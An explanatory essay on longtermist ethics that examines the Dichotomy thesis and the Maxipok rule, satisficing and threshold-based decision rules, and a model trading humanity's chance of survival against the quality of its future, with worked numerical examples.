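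### Whether adequate civilisations become near-best ones

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a society past some ethical threshold would eventually reach a near-best future, while one below it would drift towards a future worth almost nothing.

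A near-best future may be a very small target, but people can hit small targets when they aim at them, as carmakers do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that the target's size matters less than whether people with power will work out what makes a future good and then want to bring it about. They would also have to care about the good whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and believes this is the best thing to do, may have no interest in finding out whether something else is better.

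Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Forethought thinks this agreement will last only while people lack the means to pursue their ideals very far, because even small differences between ideals can lead to very different outcomes when each is pursued far enough. Good health, for example, is useful whether one wants people to feel pleasure or to get what they want. But with enough technology, a life of the greatest possible pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which those who want people to get what they want might consider a poor life.

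Some of today's agreement is also a response to pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The history of moral progress offers somewhat more hope. Views about slavery, women and democracy have improved greatly in the last few centuries, and many societies adopted more liberal values as they grew richer. But people who have absorbed modern values will tend to judge that history has moved in the right direction. The trend might have been different if another country had industrialised first or if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. It might also reflect what works in an industrial economy, in which case it would be a poor guide to an economy where human labour is worth nothing. Even if the progress is real, much of it happened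 because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens, people who don't yet exist and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

Better advice could help too. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might correct people's factual mistakes and find moral arguments that nobody has thought of. But people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now, and might refuse to follow an argument to a conclusion they disliked. In an example from Forethought, someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after many years of ethical reflection they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight, and would want to spend the money on something else. Few people would regard that as a reason to change their plans now.

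The most precise argument for convergence is about wealth. A person's desire for things that benefit themselves usually weakens as they get more of them, while a desire to do good may weaken much more slowly. Economists can represent such preferences with a quasilinear utility function,

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what the person spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goods. The function *f* flattens out, while *g* is roughly a straight line. Take *f*(*x*) = 100 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) = *y*. The first unit that this person spends on themselves is worth far more to them than a unit of moral spending, but the two are equally attractive once *x* reaches 100, since 100/*x* is then 1. With 1,000 units to spend they give 90% to moral goods, and with a million they give 99.99%. Someone who cared only a hundredth as much about morality would keep 10,000 units, but with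 a million units they would still give 99%.

If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak concern for the good could lead them to spend most of their wealth on it. But selfish desires can be linear too. Some people might want twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might each want to be the richest person alive. Each would be satisfied after winning, but their rivalry could absorb any amount of resources. A linear desire for something people wrongly believe to be moral could also absorb resources, for example by producing endless temples to the wrong god.

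Present behaviour gives the argument little support. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about how vastly richer people will behave, but technology will also give those people new ways to spend money on themselves.

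Altruists may own more in the long run, because people who care about future generations as much as their own will tend to save more. But someone can also be extremely patient on behalf of a mistaken ideology, and the most important decisions might come before saving has had time to make much difference.

Forethought's case against convergence depends on whether moral realism is true. On a realist view, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. People might discover these truths but find them so alien that they didn't want to act on them. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they might avoid learning the truth for that reason. On an antirealist view, there is no such truth for everyone to converge on. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and each might then regard the other's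 ideal future as nearly worthless. This last step assumes a fussy view, on which a small error loses most of the value. On an easygoing view, people could disagree about a lot and still produce a future that was mostly great by anyone's standard.

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's argument has tried to defend convergence using agreement theorems, which imply that rational people who share what they know should end up with the same probabilities. If everyone wants to do whatever is best but is unsure what that is, they might pool their information and converge on the same beliefs about morality. Their futures would then be alike, even if their shared beliefs were wrong. But the standard theorems assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, and convergence is doubtful precisely because people have different moral starting points. This defence also doesn't apply to people who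 want to help a particular group, or to glorify themselves, whatever morality requires.

All this makes it unlikely that nearly every surviving civilisation would end up close to the best, but it doesn't refute Dichotomy. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of a surviving future was less than 1% of what it could be, but by 2025 his estimate was between 5% and 10%. An average of 7% could come from a 7% chance of a near-best future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing, in which case Dichotomy would be true. Under Maxipok, people should also worry about the 93%, since a nearly worthless future counts as an existential catastrophe even if people live in it. Refuting Dichotomy requires showing that futures of intermediate value are reasonably likely, or that people could make them so.

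### Many owners, one universe

*Half Wasted* has an intermediate value because its galaxies have different owners. MacAskill and Assadi think something like it could easily happen. When people start to settle space, rival groups may claim territory roughly in proportion to their power. Some may use their share as well as possible while others waste theirs, and individuals may do the same with what they own. The future's value could then be anywhere between nothing and the best feasible, depending on who gets what. This could happen even if most groups converge on the right values, and even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest.

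If groups with better values held slightly more power when settlement began, the long-term future would be slightly better. This improvement could be worth a great deal across the reachable universe, but it wouldn't prevent any existential catastrophe.

Trade might bring divided futures closer to the best possible outcome. Forethought imagines one group that would be content with a common-sense utopia and another, much smaller group that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This deal works because the first group needs so little space. Two groups that each wanted every galaxy, for different purposes, would gain much less from trading. Forethought considers such compromise the most likely route to a mostly great future if such futures are hard to achieve, though it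 warns that groups might use threats instead of offers.

The reader who appealed to agreement theorems has also argued that division could support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. If groups of equal size each have an independent, even chance of using their territory perfectly and otherwise waste it, the expected value of the whole is 0.5. With two groups, the actual value has a 50% chance of being 0.5 and a 25% chance each of being 0 or 1. With 10,000 groups, it will be between 0.49 and 0.51 about 95% of the time. Surviving futures would then cluster around a single value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction until the division happened.

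This reply is correct about the spread, but Dichotomy also requires that people can't move the cluster. If better public debate before the division raised each group's chance of success from 50% to 55%, the cluster would move to about 0.55, a gain equal to a tenth of the value of survival. Groups that grow out of one civilisation are likely to share laws, technology and habits of thought, and changing any of these could affect thousands of groups at once. Having many groups therefore supports Maxipok only if people can do little to change what the groups share.

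### Uncertainty about the shape of the future

Nobody knows whether societies will converge, how many groups will own the galaxies, or how value depends on what they do. MacAskill and Assadi think this uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. Someone might give a 50% chance to the view that the future's value must be very close to 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to the view that every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. They should then give about a 40% chance to a value between 0.1 and 0.9, so their overall view of the future isn't dichotomous.

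But the average also depends on how much is at stake in each case. If futures are dichotomous only on views that make the best ones a thousand times more valuable, those views would determine almost all of the average even if we gave the other views equal weight. One argument of this kind starts from moral realism. Perhaps civilisations would converge only if realism were true, and perhaps much less would matter if it were false. MacAskill and Assadi reply that convergence could fail even if realism were true. One of their readers rejects the other premise, because many antirealists believe that people should help the poor whatever anyone's attitudes are, and see no reason to care less about this than realists do.

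The argument has more force when applied to the idea that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. On some ways of comparing theories of value, more would be at stake if this idea were true, so one might give it great weight even while thinking it unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi object that if the best uses could be a thousand times as good as typical ones, they could also be a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good. They argue that it would be unreasonable to become a hundred times less confident whenever the ratio grows a hundredfold. By the same reasoning, then, the more extreme claims would always outweigh the less extreme ones, and the expected value of the best uses would have no finite limit. This is the problem of the St Petersburg game, applied to theories of value instead of prizes.

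### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Another possible defence of Maxipok doesn't need Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, so that only catastrophes affect the long-term future. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this persistence scepticism.

Suppose the world government's effects have a probability *q* of lasting for the rest of history and otherwise fade so soon that they make no difference. The expected loss is then 0.05 × *q*, while removing the risk of extinction is still worth 0.01. The government is therefore the better choice only if *q* is below 20%.

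A thorough sceptic should also give up part of Maxipok. If dictatorships always fade, preventing one does no more for the long run than preventing any other temporary evil. What remains is a rule that MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS: maximise the probability that the civilisation humans began will survive. They point out that this rule wouldn't support work to keep AI under human control, which Ord considers the highest priority, because machines that killed everyone might carry the civilisation on. (Greaves requires survivors to be sentient, so on her definition a takeover by unfeeling machines would still be extinction.)

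MacAskill and Assadi think that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It could happen, for example, if people entrusted the enforcement of a constitution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds, but a digital enforcer could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed.

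Settling space is another way. Stars are so far apart, and an attacker's targets so hard to hit, that even a weak group might be able to hold a star system against a much stronger one. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If such defences worked, the first owners might keep their territory forever.

Events that seem temporary could determine who controls these moments. For example, a dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty, and by then have AGI that makes the regime permanent.

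Even a machine might not stay the same for so long. One reader notes that an AI would keep learning, and that new evidence might change both its plans and the meaning of the concepts used to define its goals. Rational agents also sometimes have reasons to act at random, which would give the people they control occasional chances to escape.

Even a very small chance of escape matters over such long periods. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year would last about a million years on average, which is a thousandth of a billion-year history. If it made civilisation 5% less valuable while it lasted and had no lasting effects, it would reduce the value of that history by only about 0.005%. Past institutions offer little evidence of the stability needed to last much longer. The geneticist David Reich has found that neighbouring sub-castes in Indian villages differ from one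 another more than northern Europeans differ from southern ones, because they have hardly intermarried for thousands of years. This separation has been remarkably persistent, but a few thousand years is still a tiny part of the future at stake.

However, a regime that collapses could still have lasting effects if it had already shared out the galaxies or decided which groups would own them. The case for persistence is therefore strongest for the first division of space, which might need no government to maintain it, and weaker for laws and values that people or machines would have to keep upholding.

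### Judging a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had defined existential catastrophe with Ord, replied to MacAskill and Assadi that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. Their exact version of Maxipok is a claim about which actions are best, and he doubts he would have accepted it even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. He thinks a case where the rule gives the wrong answer isn't enough reason to discard it. Critics also need to explain how people can find better options in practice, and to argue that people who look for them will do better than those who simply try to prevent catastrophe.

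Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker version of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, they would be existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already try to avoid them. He accepts that some wouldn't be, such as a division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

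The weaker version could justify relying on Maxipok most of the time. If there were ten equally likely lock-ins, nine of which would destroy 95% of the future's value and one of which would destroy 5%, the nine would account for more than 99% of the expected loss. Someone who ignored the tenth would miss very little. But the justification also depends on what people can change. If they could do nothing about the first nine and could easily prevent the tenth, the tenth would deserve all their effort.

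The practical danger with the world government is that people will misjudge how much of the future's value it would destroy. If permanent authoritarian control would destroy 95% of that value instead of 5%, creating the government would be an existential catastrophe, and anyone who realised this would make the right choice by following Maxipok. Someone who thought only about terrorists might not realise it. MacAskill and Assadi's approach at least requires people to estimate this loss, wherever they draw the line for catastrophe.

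Another reply is that governments can agree more easily on preventing extinction than on shaping the future that follows if humanity survives. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to risk killing everyone, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should last forever. Anyone who thought they knew the answer might be tempted to impose it. This is a good reason to keep extinction at the centre of international agreements. It supports Maxipok less well, because Maxipok also counts permanent stagnation and a dismal but mature civilisation as catastrophes, and people disagree about those too.

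Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would avoid much of the difficulty because they put off decisions. States could agree not to claim resources beyond the Earth for the time being, or write treaties that lapse unless each generation renews them. They could also prevent any single country or company from controlling AGI. People who want very different futures could support these measures, since each stands to lose if someone else decides first. A group that expects to decide first would have less reason to agree.

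A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that Maxipok is useless if nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to slow the development of AI, while others want careful developers to press on before reckless ones catch up, and Maxipok doesn't settle which group is right. This is a limitation of Maxipok, but equally of any rule that depends on consequences. Someone who also tries to improve the quality of the future has even more to predict.

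### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing the focus on existential risk with a focus on a wider category, "grand challenges". A grand challenge is an event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the rules for dividing space, and the institutions in charge while AGI transforms society. The world government would lower expected value by about 4%, well above the threshold.

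The threshold applies to risks to survival as well as flaws in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% raises expected value by slightly more than 0.1%, so a decision that could do this would just qualify. A decision that might make civilisation 5% less valuable forever would also qualify if the effect had at least a one in fifty chance of lasting. Nobody can measure such a chance accurately. One expert might put it at one in ten and another at one in a thousand, and the decision would count as a grand challenge on the first estimate but not on the second.

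A low threshold makes people less likely to overlook something important, but it also lets in many more decisions than anyone could study closely. To choose which to work on first, people still have to estimate how much each decision could change the value of the future, and how much of that change their own efforts could bring about.

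## Settling for a future that is good enough

Nobody can estimate the value of every future that a decision might lead to. When people face hard choices, they often avoid such estimates by deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that qualifies. The American economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Some philosophers later used the word for a different claim, that people may settle for less than the best even when getting the best would require no more effort or sacrifice. The difference matters for flawed futures because people can have a reason to stop looking for a better future without having a reason to reject one that is available.

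### Stopping a search that costs too much

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) illustrates satisficing with the sale of a house. The owner decides that any price of $15,000 or more is satisfactory. A rational owner might still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, so an owner who is offered $16,000 has to accept or refuse it without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000.

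If the owner knows how likely each offer is, they should accept any offer above the average price they can expect if they refuse. Suppose the owner has three days to sell the house, and each day's highest offer is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $20,000. On the third day they must take whatever comes, which will be $10,000 on average, so on the second day they should accept anything above $10,000. The second day's offer has an even chance of being above that, and if it is, it will average $15,000. An owner who still has the house at the start of the second day can therefore expect ½ × $15,000 + ½ × $10,000 = $12,500, so on the first day they should accept anything above $12,500.

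Few owners know these probabilities. Simon expects a real owner to start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) adds that in the long run this might even be equivalent to the best possible choice, counting the costs of searching. Satisficing in his sense is a way to do well with limited information, and an owner who had both offers would have no reason to take the lower one.

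A civilisation could satisfice in the same way. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, suppose people can settle now for a future worth 60 or spend another century looking for a better one. The search has an even chance of finding a future worth 80, and if it fails they can still have the one worth 60, so searching is worth 70 on average if they survive the century. If they have a 20% chance of dying out during that time, searching is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56, and they should settle. If the chance is 10%, searching is worth 63, and they should search.

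### When doing better costs nothing

The philosopher Michael Slote proposed the moral version in 1984 as a form of consequentialism, the family of views on which whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Consequentialists have usually held that only the best available act is right. This makes it wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes whenever the money could do more good elsewhere. Slote suggested that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even when the agent could do better without giving anything up. Similarly, an owner with both offers might reasonably take $16,000.

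*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two senses of "good enough", which can mean above some fixed level or reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley objected that views that use a fixed level permit people to prevent good things from happening for no reason, as long as enough good remains.

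Suppose a civilisation is heading for a future worth 80, and any future worth at least 10 counts as good enough. An official can press a button that permanently reduces the future's value to 12. Pressing it would benefit nobody, and the official would lose nothing by leaving it alone. By that standard, the official may press the button, even out of spite, because 12 is above 10.

A defender might reply that people may decline to improve the world but may not make it worse, which rules out pressing the button. But suppose the future worth 80 depends on a treaty that the official must renew with a signature. If the official lets the treaty lapse, the future ends up just as mediocre, even though the official has only failed to act. Both choices seem to be wrong because the official could have kept the better future so easily.

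Richard Chappell's blog post *Satisficing by Effort* (2011) therefore limits how much effort morality can demand of a person, rather than how good the outcome must be. Within that limit, the person must do as much good as possible. Leaving a button alone and signing a treaty both take little effort, so the official must do both.

The effort limit is hard to defend when slightly more effort would do far more good. Suppose morality can require at most 10 units of effort. The official can do nothing and get a future worth 12, spend 10 units and get one worth 14, or spend 11 units and get one worth 80. Under the limit, the official may stop at 10 units, although one more would add 66 to the future's value. Raising the limit to 11 solves this case, but morality would then also require the eleventh unit when it achieved almost nothing.

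*When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes that the ratio of the good people do to the burden they bear should be high enough. Say the required ratio is 5. Spending 10 units of effort to raise the future's value from 12 to 14 has a ratio of only 0.2, while spending 11 to raise it from 12 to 80 has a ratio of about 6, so the official should spend the 11. Now add an option that takes 1 unit of effort and produces a future worth 20. Its ratio is 8, so the official could stop there. Ruling that out requires comparing the extra good with the extra effort. Going from 20 to 80 adds 60 for 10 more units of effort, a ratio of 6, so the official must choose the future worth 80.

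When the whole long-term future is at stake, though, the ratio may give people very little protection. If a generation could turn *Half Wasted* into the best feasible future by living in poverty, the gain would be ten billion well-run galaxies, and the ratio would be high enough that it had to make almost any sacrifice. An effort limit would protect that generation, but might let it lose the galaxies when slightly more work would have secured them. Both proposals are about what people may refuse to do. People have an excuse for refusing a sacrifice that is too much to ask, but their excuse doesn't change how much *Half Wasted* is worth compared with extinction or the best feasible future.

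### Maximising the chance of good enough

Under maxipok, any good enough outcome will do, and the aim is to make the probability of getting one as high as possible. A. D. Roy had proposed a similar rule for investors, called "safety first", in 1952. The investor picks the lowest return that would not be a disaster, then chooses the investments least likely to return less.

Suppose an investor's disaster level is a loss of 1% in a year. A cautious fund returns 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a bold fund returns 12%, with a standard deviation of 13. If returns follow a normal distribution, the cautious fund has about a 7% chance of doing worse than −1%, against 16% for the bold one, so Roy's safety-first rule favours the cautious fund. But if the investor has to earn 4% to pay a debt, the cautious fund has about a 40% chance of falling short, against 27%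 for the bold one, and the rule favours the bold fund. The rule can recommend the more volatile investment when the investor needs a high return.

The same thing happens with futures. Suppose a government has three options:

- A gives a 95% chance of a future worth 12.
- B gives a 90% chance of a future worth 80.
- C gives a future worth 9 for certain.

If A or B fails, the result is extinction, with a value of 0.

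| Option | Expected value | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.4 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 72 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 9 | 0% | 100% |

A rule that maximises the chance of a good enough future ranks the options A, B, C when the threshold is 10 and C, A, B when it is 8. Expected value doesn't depend on the threshold and ranks them B, A, C. Choosing A over B reduces the chance of extinction by five percentage points and expected value by 60.6 units. The threshold rule would still rank A above B if B offered a future worth 100 instead of 80.

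C moves from last place to first although nothing about the futures has changed. C ranks first if the threshold is 9 or lower, A if it is above 9 and up to 12, and B if it is above 12 and up to 80. A government that already wanted a particular option could make it rank first by choosing the right threshold.

### A utility function with one step

The threshold rule may look like an alternative to expected utility theory, but it is a special case of it. Let *t* be the threshold, and let the utility of an outcome worth *x* be

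*u*(*x*) = 1 if *x* ≥ *t*, and *u*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < *t*.

Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but with *u*(*x*) in place of *x*. Outcomes below the threshold add nothing to the sum, and each outcome at or above it adds its probability. The sum is therefore the probability of reaching the threshold, so maximising expected utility means maximising that probability.

Anyone who follows the rule therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on gambles, but they have to defend the shape of the utility function. With a threshold of 10, extinction, an infernotopia and a future worth 9.9 all have the same utility, and a future worth 10 has the same utility as one worth 100. Hardly anyone believes this about the long-term future, even among people drawn to the rule.

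The identity holds only for a fixed threshold. *Risk and Uncertainty*, a paper on gambling and large numbers, warns that someone who maximises expected utility cannot in general also maximise the probability of a gain. It then considers a rule for choosing between any two options: pick the one more likely to leave you better off. Because this rule compares options with each other, it can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios, in which X yields 10, 20 and 30, Y yields 20, 30 and 10, and Z yields 30, 10 and 20. Y beats X in two of the three scenarios, Z beats Y in two, and X beats Z in two. A fixed threshold can't produce such a circle, because it gives each option a single score.

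Preferring A to B may not require anything as extreme as a step in value. Simon suggested that dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory could approximate a smoother scale on which further gains soon add little. Suppose value rises in proportion to the amount of good up to 12 and then stops. A then scores 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, B scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and C scores 9, which is the same ranking as with the threshold at 10. On this scale a future worth 9 is still much better than extinction. But the scale also implies that a future more than six times as good as A's would be no more valuable, and such a low ceiling makes bounded views hard to defend.

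Bradley's objection also applies to the threshold rule. Suppose D gives a 95% chance of a future worth 80, and succeeds and fails in exactly the same circumstances as A. D is never worse than A and usually far better, yet the rule permits a government to choose A, because both have a 95% chance of reaching 10. Using expected value to break ties would favor D, but only when the chances are exactly equal. If A's chance of success were 95.0001%, the rule would require A.

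The French economist Maurice Allais described people who use a threshold more flexibly. Clark's *Allais Paradox* quotes him as saying that prudent people begin by "fixing a maximum loss" that they don't want to exceed. In Clark's example, a man prefers a near-certain £2 million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds, although the long shot's expected gain is a billion pounds. A government could similarly rule out any option with more than a 10% chance of extinction and choose the highest expected value from the rest. It would then choose B, or A if its limit were 5%. It would still have to justify its limit, but it would always prefer D to A, because improvements above the threshold still count.

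### When a threshold is justified

One reason to use a threshold is that people know too little to be more precise. Simon's best example is chess. He estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for clearly winning positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tested. A player who searches this way wants a good move, not necessarily the best one. People might likewise be able to recognise a very good future without knowing whether to value it at 60 or 80.

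But every win in chess counts the same, so a player who has found one loses nothing by stopping there, whereas a future worth 80 is much better than one worth 12. Choosing between such futures doesn't always require precise knowledge. B has a higher expected value than A if its chance of success is above 11.4/80, or about 14%. A government that knew only that this chance was "probably better than even" would know enough to prefer B on expected value.

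The numbers for value may be even less certain than the probabilities, and an exact calculation can hide this. In his lecture, Simon notes that decision makers can look for the best solution in a simplified model of the world or for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. An expected value of 72 comes from a simplified model. If that model left out, say, a serious chance that B leads to a future of torment, a cruder test that checked for such futures could lead to a better choice.

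Thresholds can also make it easier for people to agree. As a young researcher in the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the purpose of the playgrounds, but argued constantly about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, so they could not settle the argument that way.

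For group decisions like this, Simon suggests that each member set a minimum, and that the group accept any option that meets every minimum. Suppose two countries disagree about what makes a future good and must choose among three treaties. The first country rates the resulting futures at 60, 95 and 30, and the second rates them at 55, 20 and 90. If both countries set their minimum at 50, only the first treaty is acceptable. The third has the highest total, but adding the ratings makes sense only if a unit means the same to both countries, which is not necessary when each country compares its ratings with its own minimum.

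There may be no treaty that meets both countries' minimums, especially if each exaggerates its minimum to get a better deal. The countries can then lower their demands or look for more options. People seem to look for more options naturally. When Simon gave friends and students a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds, they were extremely reluctant to choose any of the options given and tried to invent safer ones. A government that has to choose between A and B could also spend some effort looking for D.

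A threshold makes the most sense for claims that people can meet in full. Someone who owes $100 settles the debt by paying $100, and paying $200 would not settle it any better. If every person has a claim to be free from torture, to have enough to eat and to take part in governing their society, a future could meet all of these claims and still be far from the best feasible one, but the shortfall would not wrong anyone living in it.

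Even so, claims rarely justify a sudden jump in value at the point where they are met. A debtor who pays $90 has done better than one who pays nothing, so value should rise until the claim is met and then level off, as on the scale that stops at 12. A peaceful extinction like *Last Generation* need not leave any claim unmet, so anyone who thinks it falls short must care about something besides claims.

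### Choosing a threshold for later generations

Whoever sets the threshold decides which risks to take on behalf of people who can't be consulted. People alive now may be tempted to set a low threshold and choose C, because they would die in an extinction this century, while others would bear most of the loss from a mediocre future. If they choose B and it fails, the people who would have lived will never exist to complain, whereas their descendants under C can complain about the quality of the future.

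Those who decide could rely on their own values, but this may be harder to justify when the decision affects later generations. In a reader's comment on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a woman named Sheila can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A friend on the phone explains why he thinks she shouldn't. She remains sure that he is wrong, and under her theory of choice, she should act on her own view of what is best. But Sheila has at least heard her friend's reasons and could have changed her mind. Later generations can't offer their reasons to the people deciding now, and they will know things about their own lives that nobody knows today.

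Guessing what they would accept raises another difficulty, because their threshold may depend on the choice it is supposed to guide. Simon reports in his lecture that people's aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall in harsher conditions. People who grow up in a future worth 12 may regard 10 as plenty, while people who grow up in one worth 80 may regard 12 as a disaster.

People today could leave later generations room to aim higher. Suppose one future is fixed at 12, while another starts at 12 but gives its inhabitants a 20% chance of raising it to 80 and no chance of making it worse. Both are certain to reach 10, so they are equally good under a rule with a threshold of 10. But if later generations would consider anything below 20 a failure, only the second future could satisfy them.

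Suppose instead that present people don't know the right threshold and think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A future worth *x* then has an *x*% chance of reaching it, so an option's chance of producing a good enough future is its expected value divided by 100. That chance is 72% for B, 11.4% for A and 9% for C, the same ranking as expected value. To rank A first, present people would have to be more than about 92% sure that the threshold was between 9 and 12, if they spread the rest of their confidence evenly from 0 to 100.

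## Trading the chance of survival against the quality of the future

Ranking policies by expected value requires estimating how likely humanity is to survive and how good its future will be if it does. William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell combine the two estimates in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Their model suggests that people who care about the long-term future may have focused too much on survival.

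### Multiplying survival by flourishing

Let *S* be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century, and let *F* be the expected value of the future if none does. MacAskill and Trammell reserve the word "catastrophe" for events that leave the future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Futures with a catastrophe therefore add almost nothing to the sum, and

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*.

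Humanity might also die out in a later century. The model assumes that people today can't change the chance of that, so this risk lowers the value of every option by the same proportion and can be ignored when comparing them.

*S* measures more than the chance of staying alive, because some futures in which people survive also count as catastrophes. A permanent dictatorship worth 0.0005 would be one, and on a linear view a happy civilisation that never left the solar system would be another.

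In the main illustration, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but ensuring that survivors reach the best feasible future would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. According to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk completely.

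The two gains add up to 0.74, but making both changes raises the value from 0.08 to 1, a gain of 0.92. The extra 0.18 arises because improving the future also makes survival more valuable. Removing the risk adds 0.02 if we expect a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, and 0.2 if we expect all of it.

The figure of 36 depends heavily on the estimates. The general formula for the ratio is

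*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*),

which equals 1 whenever *S* and *F* are equal. Suppose someone with a bounded view values the likely futures at 0.8, about what many people would give common-sense utopia, and also puts *S* at 80%. They would see 0.16 to gain on each side. With *S* at 99% and *F* at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. MacAskill and Trammell think anything from about 2 to nearly 10,000 is reasonable, and lean towards 100.

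### Which worlds people save

The model can overstate the value of survival if the worlds most at risk of catastrophe are also the worst run. Trammell gives an example with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% for *F* and 20% for the risk. But someone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run state, so the expected value of the future they save is only 1.9%. Removing all the risk would then be worth about 0.004 instead of 0.02.

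The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can achieve far more than anyone now realises, AI would be more likely to advance too quickly for people to control, but the best futures would also contain more value. People who prevented an AI takeover would therefore tend to do so in the worlds with the most at stake. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument weaker, though they call the matter debatable.

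Extinction would also be less bad if aliens used the galaxies instead. Suppose aliens would use half the resources that humanity left behind, and would split those resources equally with humanity if the two met. Humanity would then take a quarter of its resources from aliens who could have used them. If the aliens would have used them as well as humanity can be expected to, the difference humanity makes falls from 0.1 to 0.075. The best feasible difference falls only from 1 to 0.975, so *F* falls to about 7.7%.

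### From scale to priority

A gain of 0.72 from solving a problem completely does not measure how much anyone can do to solve it. Suppose a year's work would remove a fraction *a* of the risk of catastrophe or, if spent on the quality of the future, a fraction *b* of the shortfall in *F*. The work on quality does more good only if 0.72 × *b* is greater than 0.02 × *a*, or *b* is more than a thirty-sixth of *a*.

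Forethought therefore adds estimates of how neglected each problem is and how much progress an additional person or dollar could make on it. Most people don't want to die, so there is a large potential demand for safety. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Few people would pay anything to see resources outside the solar system put to their best use. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

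But if hardly anyone cares about a problem, it may also be hard to solve. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for dividing up space or protecting the rights of digital minds probably need international agreement, and some people would resist them. The problems may also arise so late that early work is irrelevant, or so soon that a new field has no time to grow. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels the advantage of its being more neglected.

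If these two factors cancel and the ratio of scale is 100, quality should be about 100 times as important as survival. Yet Forethought claims only that the two are in "the same ballpark", because the guesses are too imprecise to support a much stronger claim. Under them, quality could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times as important as survival if the scale ratio is 100, and from 0.2 to 20 times as important if it is 2. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view and says it is why he isn't confident that quality comes first.

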